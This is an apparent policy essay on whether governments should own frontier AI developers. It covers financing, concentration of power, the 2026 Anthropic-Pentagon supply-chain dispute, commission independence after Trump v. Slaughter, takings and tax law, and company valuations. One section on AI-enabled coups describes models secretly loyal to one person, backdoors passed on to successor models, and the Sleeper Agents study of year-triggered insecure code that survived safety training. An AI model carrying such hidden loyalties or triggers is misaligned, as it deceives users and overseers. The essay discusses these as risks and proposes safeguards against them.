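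State ownership isn't always slow. The US Army's atomic bomb program took about three years from its formal start to a working weapon, and France finished reactors faster than most private utilities. Both had a fixed goal and priority access to the country's engineers, and France could choose one design and repeat it. The government's delay in giving Inmos its second £25 million is a more worrying precedent for AI, because a frontier developer has to keep changing its design. The lead among AI models changes hands about every seven weeks, so a rule that a ministry must approve each new method could put a public developer behind in a few months.

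In principle, a large government can raise money more easily than an AI developer because it can borrow more cheaply than any company. The sums needed are very large. Anthropic's commitments of about $895 billion are several times what France spent on its entire reactor fleet, even after adjusting for inflation. A government would have to be willing to keep borrowing on this scale every year. Congress has limited the total debt of the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) to $30 billion since 1979, which is less than half of what Anthropic must pay within twelve months. If a government bought an AI developer and financed it like TVA, the developer's technology would soon be outdated.

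Harm to outsiders is the best reason for public ownership in Hart and colleagues' model, but in practice secrecy weakens that argument the most. The model assumes a government that acts for society, and people can hold a government to that only if they know what it is doing. Hanford's neighbors couldn't object to a release they didn't know about. Secrecy would be hard to avoid in a public AI developer, because a government that took control for security reasons would want to classify much of the work.

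AI development is harder to divide between companies and the government than weapons development. Private companies could design the models and the government could keep the most dangerous ones, but a company possesses a model as soon as it finishes training it, and the model is sometimes dangerous before then. One possible compromise, based on the contractor system at Los Alamos, is for the government to own the computers and the finished models while a contractor employs the researchers. Officials could then stop a training run the same day, and the researchers would not have to be on the civil service pay scale. But Los Alamos had only one customer, while a contractor that ran ChatGPT would have hundreds of millions, and the government would have to decide what they could use it for.

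## Would state ownership spread power or concentrate it further?

A government that took over a frontier developer would already have an army, a police force, prosecutors and the power to make law. The two dozen people who now control the leading developers have a great deal of power that voters never gave them, but they cannot imprison anyone. When a president wants to use their models for something they think is wrong, he has to persuade them, get a law through Congress or win in court. If his own appointees ran the company, he could order them to do it. State ownership could therefore remove one of the few organizations able to refuse the state, even if its purpose is to make AI accountable to the public.

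State ownership of frontier AI raises a worry about concentrated power that state ownership of a steel mill rarely does, because AI may become able to do work that rulers have always needed other people to do.

### Coups with fewer people

In August 1991 a group of Soviet officials tried to depose Mikhail Gorbachev and ordered an elite KGB unit to storm the Russian parliament building. The unit's officers refused, and the coup collapsed after three days. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that the need for many people's cooperation has long protected countries against coups, and that AI could remove that protection.

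They worry first about AI workers that are loyal to one leader. A head of government could acquire such workers openly by buying AI systems for the army and the prosecutors' offices and having the systems follow his instructions. In 1973 the US attorney general and his deputy left office rather than dismiss the prosecutor investigating President Nixon, and the outcry helped force Nixon to resign. An AI system trained to obey would have carried out the order without a public refusal.

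OpenAI's employees got Sam Altman reinstated as chief executive in 2023 by threatening to resign, which worked because the company couldn't run without them. Once AI systems do most of the research, such a threat will carry much less weight, even when staff make it to stop a chief executive who has gone too far.

A model could also be secretly loyal to one person while appearing to serve all its users, and act on that loyalty only when an opportunity arose. If it helped to train its successor, it could pass the loyalty on. Hubinger and colleagues showed in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) that part of this is possible. They trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert weaknesses when told it was 2024, and standard safety training failed to remove the behavior. A company chief is better placed to plant a hidden loyalty than a president is, because his engineers train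 the model while the military only buys it. State ownership would give the president's appointees the same opportunity, and there would be no outside buyer with a reason to check their work.

The last danger is exclusive access to the most useful capabilities, such as planning, hacking or designing weapons. A company chief gets a new model before anyone else and can keep using it while delaying its release. A head of government could classify the model and keep it from Congress, the courts and the opposition.

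Most ways of seizing control of a country require both capable AI and armed force. The head of an AI company has the models but no soldiers, so he would have to secretly make the AI systems that the military uses loyal to him, or build his own weapons. A head of government already commands soldiers, and full nationalization would also give him control of the models, which he now has to get from companies.

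These forecasts assume AI that can replace most soldiers, officials or researchers. But a public owner might hold its shares for decades, so it makes sense to judge the arrangement by what AI could do later as well as what it does now.

Rulers also need taxpayers. The political scientist Michael Ross found in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) that countries that rely on oil exports tend to be less democratic, partly because their governments can raise money without taxing their citizens. Norway, which was a settled democracy before it found oil, avoided this. A state that owned very profitable AI companies might need its citizens less, both as taxpayers and as workers. The Sanders fund wouldn't bring the government close to that point, since $350 billion a year is only about 5% of federal spending.

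### One project or several?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, considers private control the greater danger, partly because he trusts the constitutional checks on a president more than the self-restraint of a chief executive. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), he expects AI systems to take over AI research within a few years and then improve so quickly that whoever has them gains a decisive military advantage. He expects Chinese spies to try to steal the models and doubts that a start-up could stop them. He therefore expects some kind of government project by 2027 or 2028, with vetted researchers in secure facilities. The companies might stay formally private and work for the government much as defense contractors do.

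The worry about spies is reasonable. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) reported that no AI company met even the third of five security levels defined by the research organization RAND, so none could be expected to stop criminal gangs or disloyal employees. Foreign intelligence services are much more capable than either. But government control doesn't guarantee security, as the spies at Los Alamos showed, and a government can help protect several private developers without owning them. The constitutional checks depend on judges, officers and officials whom a president can't do without. If AI workers could replace the officers and officials, those checks would weaken just when Aschenbrenner's project relied on them.

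The research organization Forethought, which also published *AI-Enabled Coups*, compared a single Western AGI project with several in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). A single project would end the race among Western developers but might intensify the race with China. Thieves would have fewer targets, but the remaining one would be more valuable. Forethought found the net effect hard to judge and tentatively opposed a single project because it would concentrate power.

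Each additional developer adds another leader who might misuse his position, which complicates the case for having several. Suppose, for illustration, that every project has a 5% chance over ten years that its leader tries to seize power, and that if there were only one project, nobody could stop its leader. With one project, the risk of a successful seizure is then 5%. With five independent projects, the chance that at least one leader tries is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Five projects are therefore safer only if the other four, together with the government, can stop more than 78% of the attempts.

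They probably could if the developers stayed as close together as they are now, but they might not if AI sped up AI research so much that a two-month lead became overwhelming. The calculation also treats all leaders alike, but a president with the only project would start with far more force than a chief executive.

Belfield proposes a third arrangement, in which the United States and its allies would train frontier models together with private companies. It would begin with a pilot project, expand gradually and later absorb the remaining projects. He thinks it could be more legitimate and less prone to misuse than a project run by big technology companies or by one country. Access to advanced chips would be a reason to join. The allies would have some leverage of their own, because many steps in making those chips each depend on one to three companies, some of them in the Netherlands, Taiwan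 and Japan.

This plan would divide control among governments, but it would still concentrate power because it would leave only one Western developer. The allies would also have to trust the host country. In 1943 the United States and Britain agreed that neither would use an atomic bomb without the other's consent. Three years later Congress cut off nuclear cooperation with Britain, whose scientists had helped build the bomb. Allies could protect themselves by insisting on having computing power and copies of the models on their own soil, although every extra copy would be another target for thieves.

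### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The best evidence of how much a private company's refusal matters comes from a 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025 (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes," but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

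The Pentagon had a serious argument. Voters elect a government to run the armed forces, and few people would want a supplier to decide which lawful operations an army may carry out. But old laws can set loose limits. US agencies have bought commercial data about Americans that they would otherwise have needed a warrant to collect, and AI makes such data much easier to search. The officials who want to use a model are also the first to judge whether the use is legal. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, reported in March 2026 that the Pentagon had sharply cut back testing of major weapons and assessment of the risks to civilians, so its internal checks were getting weaker too.

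When the talks failed, Trump ordered federal agencies to cut ties with Anthropic, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labeled the company a supply-chain risk, MeriTalk reports. Hegseth based his March 3 determination on two laws, and Anthropic challenged it in two courts. On March 26, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the wider ban. On April 8, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation, although it accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer "some irreparable harm" in the meantime, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026).

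The final rulings also went in opposite directions, largely because the two laws define a supply-chain risk differently.

| Law | Who might tamper with the system | Ruling | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A military procurement law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | An "adversary" | San Francisco, August 27: unlawful | A permanent injunction blocks the designation |
| Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act | "Any person" | Washington, September 25: lawful, by two votes to one | The Pentagon can exclude Claude from its contracts |

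The San Francisco court also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking out, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The Washington majority found "no causal connection" between the company's public statements and the label, which it attributed to the failed negotiations.

The Washington judges had to decide only whether Hegseth's worry was reasonable. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes the evidence they accepted. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said a possible Pentagon operation would violate its terms of use. Officials feared soldiers could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic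 could alter the models after delivery, but the majority thought how the company trained Claude was enough to create a risk. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, would have required malicious intent.

The ruling could affect companies far beyond AI. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a logistics company would become a supply-chain risk by refusing to send its employees into a war zone without enough protection. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on November 18. The full court hadn't decided by November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would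 probably grant a rehearing, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings for the executive.

For now, Anthropic is excluded from Pentagon work but not from the rest of government. Contractors must remove Claude from Pentagon projects only if a contracting officer tells them to in writing, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. On December 1, unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reported that approved security teams in the US public sector could now use Claude Mythos 5.2, a model for finding software flaws, on Amazon's government cloud. Some participants in an earlier trial had reported at least 129,000 verified flaws in four months.

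Anthropic's refusal didn't keep frontier AI from the Pentagon. On May 1 the department announced agreements with seven other companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, for "lawful operational use," according to The Washington Times (2026). OpenAI says its contracts bar mass domestic surveillance and the direction of autonomous weapons (Broadband Breakfast, *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). If those bans are as firm as they sound, the Pentagon gave OpenAI roughly the terms it punished Anthropic for demanding. Or the contracts may let the Pentagon decide what "mass surveillance" means.

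Competition makes a private company's refusal less effective, because the customer can go to another supplier. It also prevents a single company from holding a veto over national defense, as it would if it had the only capable model.

Still, the refusal made the terms of a military contract a public issue and forced the government to defend itself before judges, which an objection inside a state-owned company probably couldn't have done. Anthropic could afford the fight because most of its customers are private and $200 million is a tiny sum for a company of its size. A smaller defense contractor might have given in at once. If the government had owned Anthropic, Hegseth's demand would have gone to government-appointed directors, who would hardly have sued the government. A company owned entirely by the government also couldn't easily claim a right to free speech against it. Anthropic's researchers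 could have resigned in public, but the government would have kept the model.

### Would ownership give a president more power?

The economist Dean Baker opposes giving Trump more power over companies because of how Trump uses the power he already has. In remarks quoted by the People's Policy Project, Baker said Trump was using the government to enrich himself and his family, and to make private businesses suppress criticism, citing the Colbert show on CBS as an example.

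The People's Policy Project finds this argument baffling. The government owns no part of CBS, so the example shows that Trump can coerce businesses without public ownership. The group adds that he shut down Anthropic's Fable model "with the flick of a pen," which may overstate an order that Khaleej Times described as a suspension of foreign nationals' access. The group says his power over companies that the government does own, such as the Postal Service, Amtrak and the TVA, has "not amounted to much." Its main examples of that power are the halted outsourcing at the TVA and the plant that U.S. Steel had to keep open. It concludes that there is little to fear from a public fund if Trump is the worst person who might control it.

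The group is right that private ownership gives limited protection, and the Pentagon dispute supports this. But its account of public companies is too favorable, because it omits the dismissals that left the TVA's board unable to act for most of 2025. These companies are also hard to use for coercion. A president can't do much to his opponents with a passenger railway, but he could use a frontier model to search their communications or break into their computers.

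Coercion from outside also leaves evidence. To pressure Anthropic, the government had to cite particular laws, give reasons and answer a lawsuit. A director who represents the government can make the same demand privately, in a board meeting or over dinner. The People's Policy Project counts speed and detailed control as the main advantages of ownership, but a president with bad intentions would value them too.

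Adam Thierer, writing for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objects to government control under any president. His most persuasive argument is about speech. Officials with a say in how companies design their models would also have a say in what the models tell people, and Thierer expects them to use it against ideas and groups they dislike. He points to Brendan Carr, the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, who threatened broadcasters' licenses over their coverage of the Iran war and over late-night jokes about Trump. Bias could be harder to detect in an AI model than in a news program, because the model can give every user a different answer.

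Broadcasters are private companies too, so Carr's threats are further evidence that a government can coerce companies it doesn't own. But he could threaten them because they need a license to use the airwaves, which Thierer counts as a form of government ownership. A government that owned the data centers could have similar power over any developer that rented them.

Thierer also fears that officials and companies will grow too close. He quotes the economist Alfred Kahn, who wrote in 1971 that a commission responsible for an industry gradually comes to confuse the public's interest with the existing companies' interest. President Carter later put Kahn in charge of the board that regulated airline routes and fares. Kahn decided that the only effective remedy was to abolish the board, and he worked with the administration and Congress to do so. An AI commission would have an even stronger reason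 to protect the existing companies, because the public would own part of them.

Thierer's case is weakest where he contrasts public ownership with thousands of entrepreneurs competing in open markets. That describes the companies that build products on frontier models fairly well, but five developers at the frontier are not a decentralized system. His argument is a good reason not to replace those five with one public developer, but a much weaker reason to leave their owners alone.

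### Can a commission stay independent?

Sanders's bill addresses the worry about presidential control by giving the fund's votes to a seven-member commission. Members would serve fixed terms and be chosen from lists supplied by Congress, with a limit on how many could belong to the same party. Eleven days after Sanders introduced the bill, the Supreme Court took away much of the legal basis for such a commission.

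The case began in March 2025, when Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, the two Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), without giving a cause. The law allowed a president to remove commissioners only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office," the ABA Journal notes. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled for Trump by six votes to three in Trump v. Slaughter. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, so he must be able to dismiss anyone who exercises it for him. The court overruled Humphrey's Executor, a 1935 decision that Congress had relied on when it created dozens of independent commissions.

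Sanders's bill would protect its commissioners with the same three grounds for removal. Its defenders probably couldn't save that protection by arguing that the commission would only vote shares, as any investor does, and wouldn't regulate anyone. The majority said that an agency exercises executive power when it carries out a mandate from Congress "against private parties," and this commission would use shares taken from private companies to pursue goals that Congress had set. On the same day, in Trump v. Cook, the court let the governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, keep their protection because of the bank's "distinct historical tradition," but a new AI commission would have no such tradition.

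A five-year term would then limit how long a commissioner could serve, but wouldn't prevent earlier removal. The limit of four members from one party is also weak protection, because it doesn't require the president to keep anyone from the other party. The FTC usually had three members from the president's party and two from the opposition, according to BBC's *US Supreme Court ruling lets Trump fire top official on FTC*. Trump dismissed both opposition members at once.

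The congressional lists might be a stronger safeguard. A president could dismiss a commissioner but would have to pick the replacement from names supplied by the Speaker of the House or the Senate majority leader. Democrats will hold both posts from January 2027, so Trump couldn't easily fill the commission with loyalists. The lists would constrain the president little, however, if his own party ran Congress. A president could also leave seats empty, or argue in court that compulsory lists interfere with his constitutional power to nominate officials.

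The Congressional Research Service suggests other tools that the ruling leaves available. Congress can require Senate consent to appointments, a quorum, or more than a simple majority for decisions. If the AI commission needed five of its seven votes to act, at least one member from outside the largest party would have to agree, since no party could have more than four members. If the president dismissed the three members from outside that party, the remaining four would be too few to act.

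When writing the rest of the law, Congress would have to decide which effect of paralysis it would rather risk. If nobody could vote the fund's shares, private shareholders would run the companies alone. If every new model needed the commission's approval, no company could release one while the commission was paralyzed, and a president could use that to hold up the whole industry.

Congress could also split the votes among owners whom a president can't dismiss. If it gave the fund's half of each company to the 50 states, each state would hold 1%. Governors and legislatures answer to their own voters, and Alaska has shown that a state can manage a large fund for decades. But dividing the public's votes would help a large private shareholder. In an AI business split off from SpaceX, Musk's 41% plus the votes of ten states would make a majority, and he could offer those states data centers to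 win their votes.

### When would ownership spread power?

Public ownership spreads power if it lets more people stop a dangerous decision and lets no one make such a decision alone. This requires some capable developers to stay outside the government's control. A public option that competes with private companies meets this condition, but a single national project doesn't. The half stakes in Sanders's bill would meet it only while the public and private halves remained independent. A founder and a president who each controlled half the votes would have complete control if they were allies, as they were in 2024 when Musk spent more than $250 million to help elect Trump.

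The person who appoints the public's representatives shouldn't also be able to dismiss them at will. After Trump v. Slaughter, federal commissioners probably can't be protected from such dismissal, which is an argument for giving at least some of the votes to states or to trustees outside the executive branch.

Outsiders must also be able to see and challenge the owner's orders. Sanders's commission would publish its shareholder votes every quarter, but officials could direct a company through its board without a shareholder vote. A law could require the government to put every instruction to a developer in writing and publish it or, for secret work, give it to a congressional committee. The law could also let the company's employees ask a court to block an illegal instruction.

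Davidson and his co-authors recommend further safeguards: training AI systems to follow the law instead of any particular leader, letting independent experts look for hidden loyalties, recording how insiders use the most powerful capabilities, and having the armed forces rely on more than one developer. Private companies need the same precautions, but a government might more easily exempt its own models from inspection by declaring them secret.

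Congress would have to put all this into the same law that transfers the shares, because a president who already controlled them could veto any later limit on his power.

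## Could a government lawfully take over an AI company, and at what price?

A president who wanted to take over a frontier developer would need Congress to authorize it. In April 1952, during the Korean War, steelworkers were about to strike, and President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills. The companies sued, and in June the Supreme Court ruled six to three in Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer, still the leading case, that Truman had no such power. No statute authorized the seizure, and in 1947 Congress had rejected a proposal to let the government seize plants in labor disputes. Truman gave the mills back, and the strike went ahead.

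Lawyers still rely on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion in the case. He wrote that a president's power is strongest when Congress has authorized the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the president acts against its wishes. An order to seize OpenAI would probably fall into the weakest category, because Congress has set out when a president may take over a company, and those conditions don't fit a frontier developer.

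One such law, from 1948, lets the president take over a plant whose owner refuses certain military orders, in return for fair payment. It covers goods that Congress has authorized exclusively for the armed forces, so it doesn't apply to ChatGPT. The Defense Production Act of 1950 is broader but doesn't transfer ownership. It lets the president make a company fill the government's defense orders before anyone else's. The Pentagon reportedly threatened to use the act against Anthropic in February 2026. No court has decided whether the act could force a developer to supply a model without its usual limits. The original act also let the president requisition equipment and materials for payment, but that part expired in 1953.

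### Buying the shares, or taking them and paying

A purchase from willing owners raises the fewest legal problems. Congress still has to approve the money, and a federal agency can't acquire a corporation to act as an agency unless a law specifically allows it. The Trump administration has bought its smaller stakes in companies with money that Congress provided for other programs, and Mint reports that analysts describe the legal authority for many of these deals as "untested." According to Leddy, Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute says a president can't create a formal sovereign wealth fund by executive order.

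If the owners refused to sell, Congress could authorize a compulsory taking. The Fifth Amendment allows the government to take private property only for public use and with "just compensation." The first condition is easy to meet, since in 2005 the Supreme Court let a Connecticut city take people's homes for a private development. Meeting the second would be expensive, because compensation is normally the market price, though courts ignore any rise or fall caused by the government's own plan. The army took over a laundry during the Second World War, and in 1949 the Supreme Court ruled that it had to pay for the customers the laundry lost as well as for the use of its machines. By the same reasoning, a government that took OpenAI would have to pay for a working business, even if the researchers then left.

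OpenAI's latest valuation is $1.25 trillion, from a November funding round in which it had hoped for about $1.4 trillion, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, confirmed the valuation in a television interview, Journal du Net's *OpenAI lève 11 milliards de dollars pour une valorisation de 1 250 milliards* (2026) reports. Anthropic was worth $1.62 trillion on December 3, when its shares closed at $121.04, according to finanzen.at's *Anthropic Stock Is Up 45.8% in a Week* (2026). The table compares these valuations with federal spending, which was about $7 trillion in fiscal year 2025.

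| Share of the stock | OpenAI | Anthropic | Both | Both, compared with a year's federal spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $62.5 billion | $81 billion | $143.5 billion | 2% |
| 51% | $638 billion | $826 billion | $1.46 trillion | 21% |
| 100% | $1.25 trillion | $1.62 trillion | $2.87 trillion | 41% |

If the government borrowed the full $2.87 trillion at 4%, it would pay about $115 billion a year in interest. Google, Meta and xAI would still be privately owned.

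The price would probably be higher. Anthropic's $1.62 trillion counts only existing shares. At the listing price, including options and other rights to future shares raised the company's valuation from about $1.1 trillion to about $1.5 trillion, according to The Tech Portal. The same ratio today gives about $2.2 trillion. The government would have to buy out those rights too, though it could subtract what their holders would have paid for the shares. Buyers of whole companies also usually pay well above the market price. With a 30% premium, the two companies would cost about $4.5 trillion.

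The price would depend heavily on the date of the taking. CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades* reports that Anthropic's shares fell as low as $73.85 on November 25. At that price, the company was worth around $990 billion. Eight days later, it was worth about $630 billion more. Shareholders would have good reason to argue over which week, or even which day, a court used to value the company.

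Owning 51% of the ordinary shares also wouldn't give the government control of these companies. Anthropic's founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust would keep their special shares, and the OpenAI Foundation would keep its right to appoint OpenAI's directors. Congress could take those rights as well, but it is hard to say what compensation it would owe. The trust's share, for example, pays no profit and has no market price.

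### The bill after the purchase

A new owner would have to cover the companies' losses and keep buying computing power. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, excluding $2.6 billion of stock paid to employees, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. A public owner that replaced the stock with cash would lose about $54 billion a year at that rate. Anthropic is much closer to breaking even, with third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion and an operating loss of $567 million, according to The Tech Portal. At that rate, it would lose a little over $2 billion a year. Together, the two companies' annual losses would be more than twice NASA's budget.

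Their plans for computing power are much larger. OpenAI spent roughly $34 billion on data centers and computing in 2025, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI targets mind-boggling $1.2 trillion valuation in shock new funding talks* (2026). It has said it will spend more than $1.4 trillion on infrastructure in the coming years, The Straits Times' *OpenAI valued at $1 trillion after record $157 billion funding round* reports. In 2025 Altman said that spending would be spread over eight years, an average of $175 billion a year. With the nearly $70 billion that Anthropic must pay within twelve months, the two companies would need about $245 billion a year.

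Customers would pay part of this. The companies' third-quarter revenue, annualized, is about $108 billion and growing fast. But a government that made the models free, or stopped selling them to some customers, would have to replace the lost income with taxes. OpenAI's plan isn't binding, and a public owner could spend less if it accepted falling behind.

### Is a share tax a tax or a taking?

Sanders's bill would let the government avoid paying for companies' shares by collecting them as a tax. The government owes no compensation for taxes, so it would pay nothing for a $7 trillion fund if the courts agreed that this was a tax. No court has ruled on a tax like this one, and law professors disagree about it.

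Ilya Somin, who teaches law at George Mason University, argues in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (2026) that calling the plan a tax doesn't stop it from being a taking. If it did, the government could take over a house by calling the seizure a tax payable in land-use rights. Taking a smaller percentage wouldn't help, because the Supreme Court has found a taking even where New York made a landlord accept a cable box on a small part of her roof. Somin also points out that Sanders openly wants control of the companies, whereas an ordinary tax leaves the owner in charge. The bill's text, as quoted in Reason's *Bernie Sanders proposes AI tax to give everyone 1000 a month* (2026), supports him, because it puts the fund's public goals first even when that "conflicts with the financial interests of the company or its other equity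 holders."

The main defense comes from Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz, two law professors who say that Sanders put their idea into practice. Their *Sharing the Algorithm* argues that the taxing power lets the government claim property without paying for it, as long as the property goes toward the general welfare. They argue that a tax doesn't have to be in cash, and that issuing new shares confiscates nobody's existing shares, although it makes them worth less. Their *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left* relies on a 1929 case in which the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells, which the state used to rebuild its oyster beds.

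The oyster case is weaker support than it seems. Maryland asked for only a tenth of the shells, or their value in money. The Supreme Court also explained in 2015 that the oysters had originally belonged to the state. It made that point in a case about raisins, where it ruled that a federal program was a taking because it made growers hand over part of their crop, 47% of it in one year, to keep prices up.

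By claiming that the public created the training data, Sanders is in effect trying to make AI more like the oysters than the raisins. But Maryland law gave the state ownership of its oysters, and no American law gives the public ownership of everything people have written. The raisin growers lost actual raisins, while AI shareholders would keep all their shares. That difference may not persuade a judge, since the shareholders would still lose half the value and half the votes, as they would if the government took half their shares.

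Bearer-Friend and Polcz say the biggest obstacle to their plan is fungibility, which means one unit of a thing is as good as another. Under one legal test, a government demand for money or something equally interchangeable is a tax, while a demand for a particular asset is a taking. A listed share is close to cash because its owner can sell it in seconds. But OpenAI's shares aren't listed, and Anthropic's trust holds the only share of its kind. Voting rights also make a share different from cash.

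Congress could let companies pay the same value in money, as Maryland did, but few could afford to. Anthropic, for example, had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and half of the company is now worth about $810 billion. Most developers would have to hand over shares anyway, so a court might decide that they had no real choice.

### Would it have to be apportioned?

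The bill could fail even if it is a genuine tax. The Virginia Law Review article *Moore v. United States* (2025) explains that the Constitution requires Congress to apportion any "direct" tax among the states by population, so that a state with twice as many people pays twice as much. In practice, a tax on half of every AI company is impossible to apportion this way. California has about 60 times as many people as Vermont, so if California's AI companies handed over $3 trillion of stock, Vermont would have to supply $50 billion, though no frontier developer is based there.

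The Sixteenth Amendment exempts income taxes from this rule, but half of a company's stock isn't income. The bill therefore calls its charge an excise, a tax on an activity, which doesn't need apportionment. The best precedent is a 1911 case in which the Supreme Court upheld a 1% tax on corporate profits as an excise on doing business as a corporation. A tax of half a company's stock is much harder to describe as a tax on its activity, because a company with $201 million in AI sales would owe the same share of its stock as one with $60 billion. Bearer-Friend and Polcz concede that in economic effect the charge "is likely to be viewed as a property tax," and the Supreme Court has treated taxes on personal property as direct.

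In 2024, the court upheld a one-time tax on Americans' share of undistributed profits in foreign companies. *Living Constitutionalism, Originalism, and the Sixteenth Amendment* (Tobin and Tobin, 2026) says the majority explicitly declined to decide whether Congress must apportion a tax on gains that people haven't yet received. *The Federal Taxing Power in Its New Constitutional Era* (Gamage and Brooks, 2026) argues that the decision left two conflicting ideas of the taxing power in place.

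Glogower (2024) argues that the court should return to reading the apportionment rule narrowly, because a broad reading protects the rich from taxes that the Constitution was never meant to prevent. In a Fox News column about Sanders's separate wealth tax, the law professor Jonathan Turley takes the opposite view and argues that the amendment allowed only taxes on income.

If a court found that the share tax was an unapportioned direct tax, the government would have to give the shares back. If the court found that it was a taking, the government would normally keep the shares and pay for them, at a cost of about $7 trillion, or a year of federal spending. A judge might instead strike the law down because Congress never agreed to spend so much.

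Given the raisin case and the doubts about apportionment, the bill would probably lose in court. Dean Baker's alternative, an income tax payable in non-voting shares, would be safer because it taxes income and leaves the owners in control.

### AIG and the price of a failing company

A government can get a company for much less when the company is about to fail. In September 2008 the insurer AIG was days from bankruptcy, and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York agreed to lend it up to $85 billion. In return the government took 79.9% of the company in new stock, which diluted the existing shareholders. Starr International, a large AIG shareholder run by AIG's former chief executive Maurice Greenberg, sued the government for tens of billions of dollars.

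The trial judge in Starr v. United States ruled in 2015 that the Federal Reserve had no legal authority to demand AIG stock in return for its loan. But he awarded Starr nothing, because without the loan AIG would have gone bankrupt and its shareholders would probably have lost everything. Two years later an appeals court threw out his ruling against the government without deciding whether the demand was legal. It held that the claim belonged to AIG rather than to its shareholders, and AIG's board had chosen not to sue.

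The second ruling could also affect a share tax. Federal law generally stops companies from suing to block a tax before they pay it, so a developer would have to hand over the shares first and then sue to recover them. By then the fund might hold half the seats on the developer's board, and its directors could tie a vote on whether to sue. A careful board would authorize the lawsuit before the transfer.

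The US government couldn't easily repeat the AIG deal with an AI developer. In 2010 Congress limited the Federal Reserve's emergency loans to programs open to many borrowers, so the Fed can no longer design one to rescue a single company. Congress would have to approve the money, as it did for the fund that rescued General Motors.

The government could instead wait for bankruptcy and bid for the assets. Shareholders are paid last in bankruptcy and usually get nothing, and a bankrupt company can reject many of its contracts. The government could buy Anthropic's models and equipment without taking on most of its roughly $895 billion of commitments. Cloud companies and chip makers would then lose orders they expected, and some might need help too. The government would also have to outbid Google or Amazon, unless antitrust officials kept them out of the auction.

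### Nationalization after a crash

Schneier and Sanders proposed in August 2026 that the government take over OpenAI and Anthropic if investors give up on them. They doubt that either company can make a lasting profit. A new model is expensive to train and loses its value within months, rivals sell products that work much the same, and Chinese and open-weight developers give similar models away.

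The proposal would split each company in two. Model development would move to something like a national laboratory, overseen by Congress. The data centers would run like a public water or electricity utility, with local or regional owners and regulated prices. The new laboratories would train only on properly licensed data, take no advertising, and aim to make AI useful rather than to build artificial general intelligence. Investors and executives would get no special payout. Researchers would move to civil service pay, and those who objected could leave.

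The plan is legally strong, because the owners of a failed company have little to claim compensation for. But a low price may mean that there is little worth buying. If a model loses its value within months, the government would soon own an outdated one. The staff's ability to build the next model would last longer, but the plan would cut their pay, and they might leave. A crash would make them easier to keep, since other employers would also be hiring less. However, Google can pay AI researchers out of its advertising profits even when investors have lost interest in AI.

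A company can also be worthless to its shareholders and still very useful. Suppose people value a chatbot at $50 billion a year more than it costs to run, but competition has pushed its price down to cost. The company makes no profit, so its shares are worth nothing, but its users gain $50 billion a year. If only one such company closed, most of its users could switch to a competitor, so the case for a public rescue is strongest if several developers fail together.

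Safety is another reason for a government to step in. A bankrupt developer might own a model that is dangerous in the wrong hands, and its creditors would want to sell the model to the highest bidder. Buying the model or blocking its sale could cost the government a tiny fraction of what the company had once been worth.

The takeover would need far more money than Congress now spends on research. Schneier and Sanders cite a federal research budget of $200 billion a year and see frontier AI as a gap in it. Paying for the two companies' planned computing power alone would more than double that budget. Schneier and Sanders propose training fewer and smaller models and judging each by its cost and public benefit. That would save money, but the laboratories might no longer be at the frontier.

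Investors haven't rejected Anthropic or OpenAI so far. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its listing in November and sold another $26 billion of stock privately. OpenAI's valuation has risen by almost half since March, although it had to cut its fundraising target from at least $30 billion to between $15 billion and $20 billion, according to Nairametrics.

### Britain, the EU and foreign shareholders

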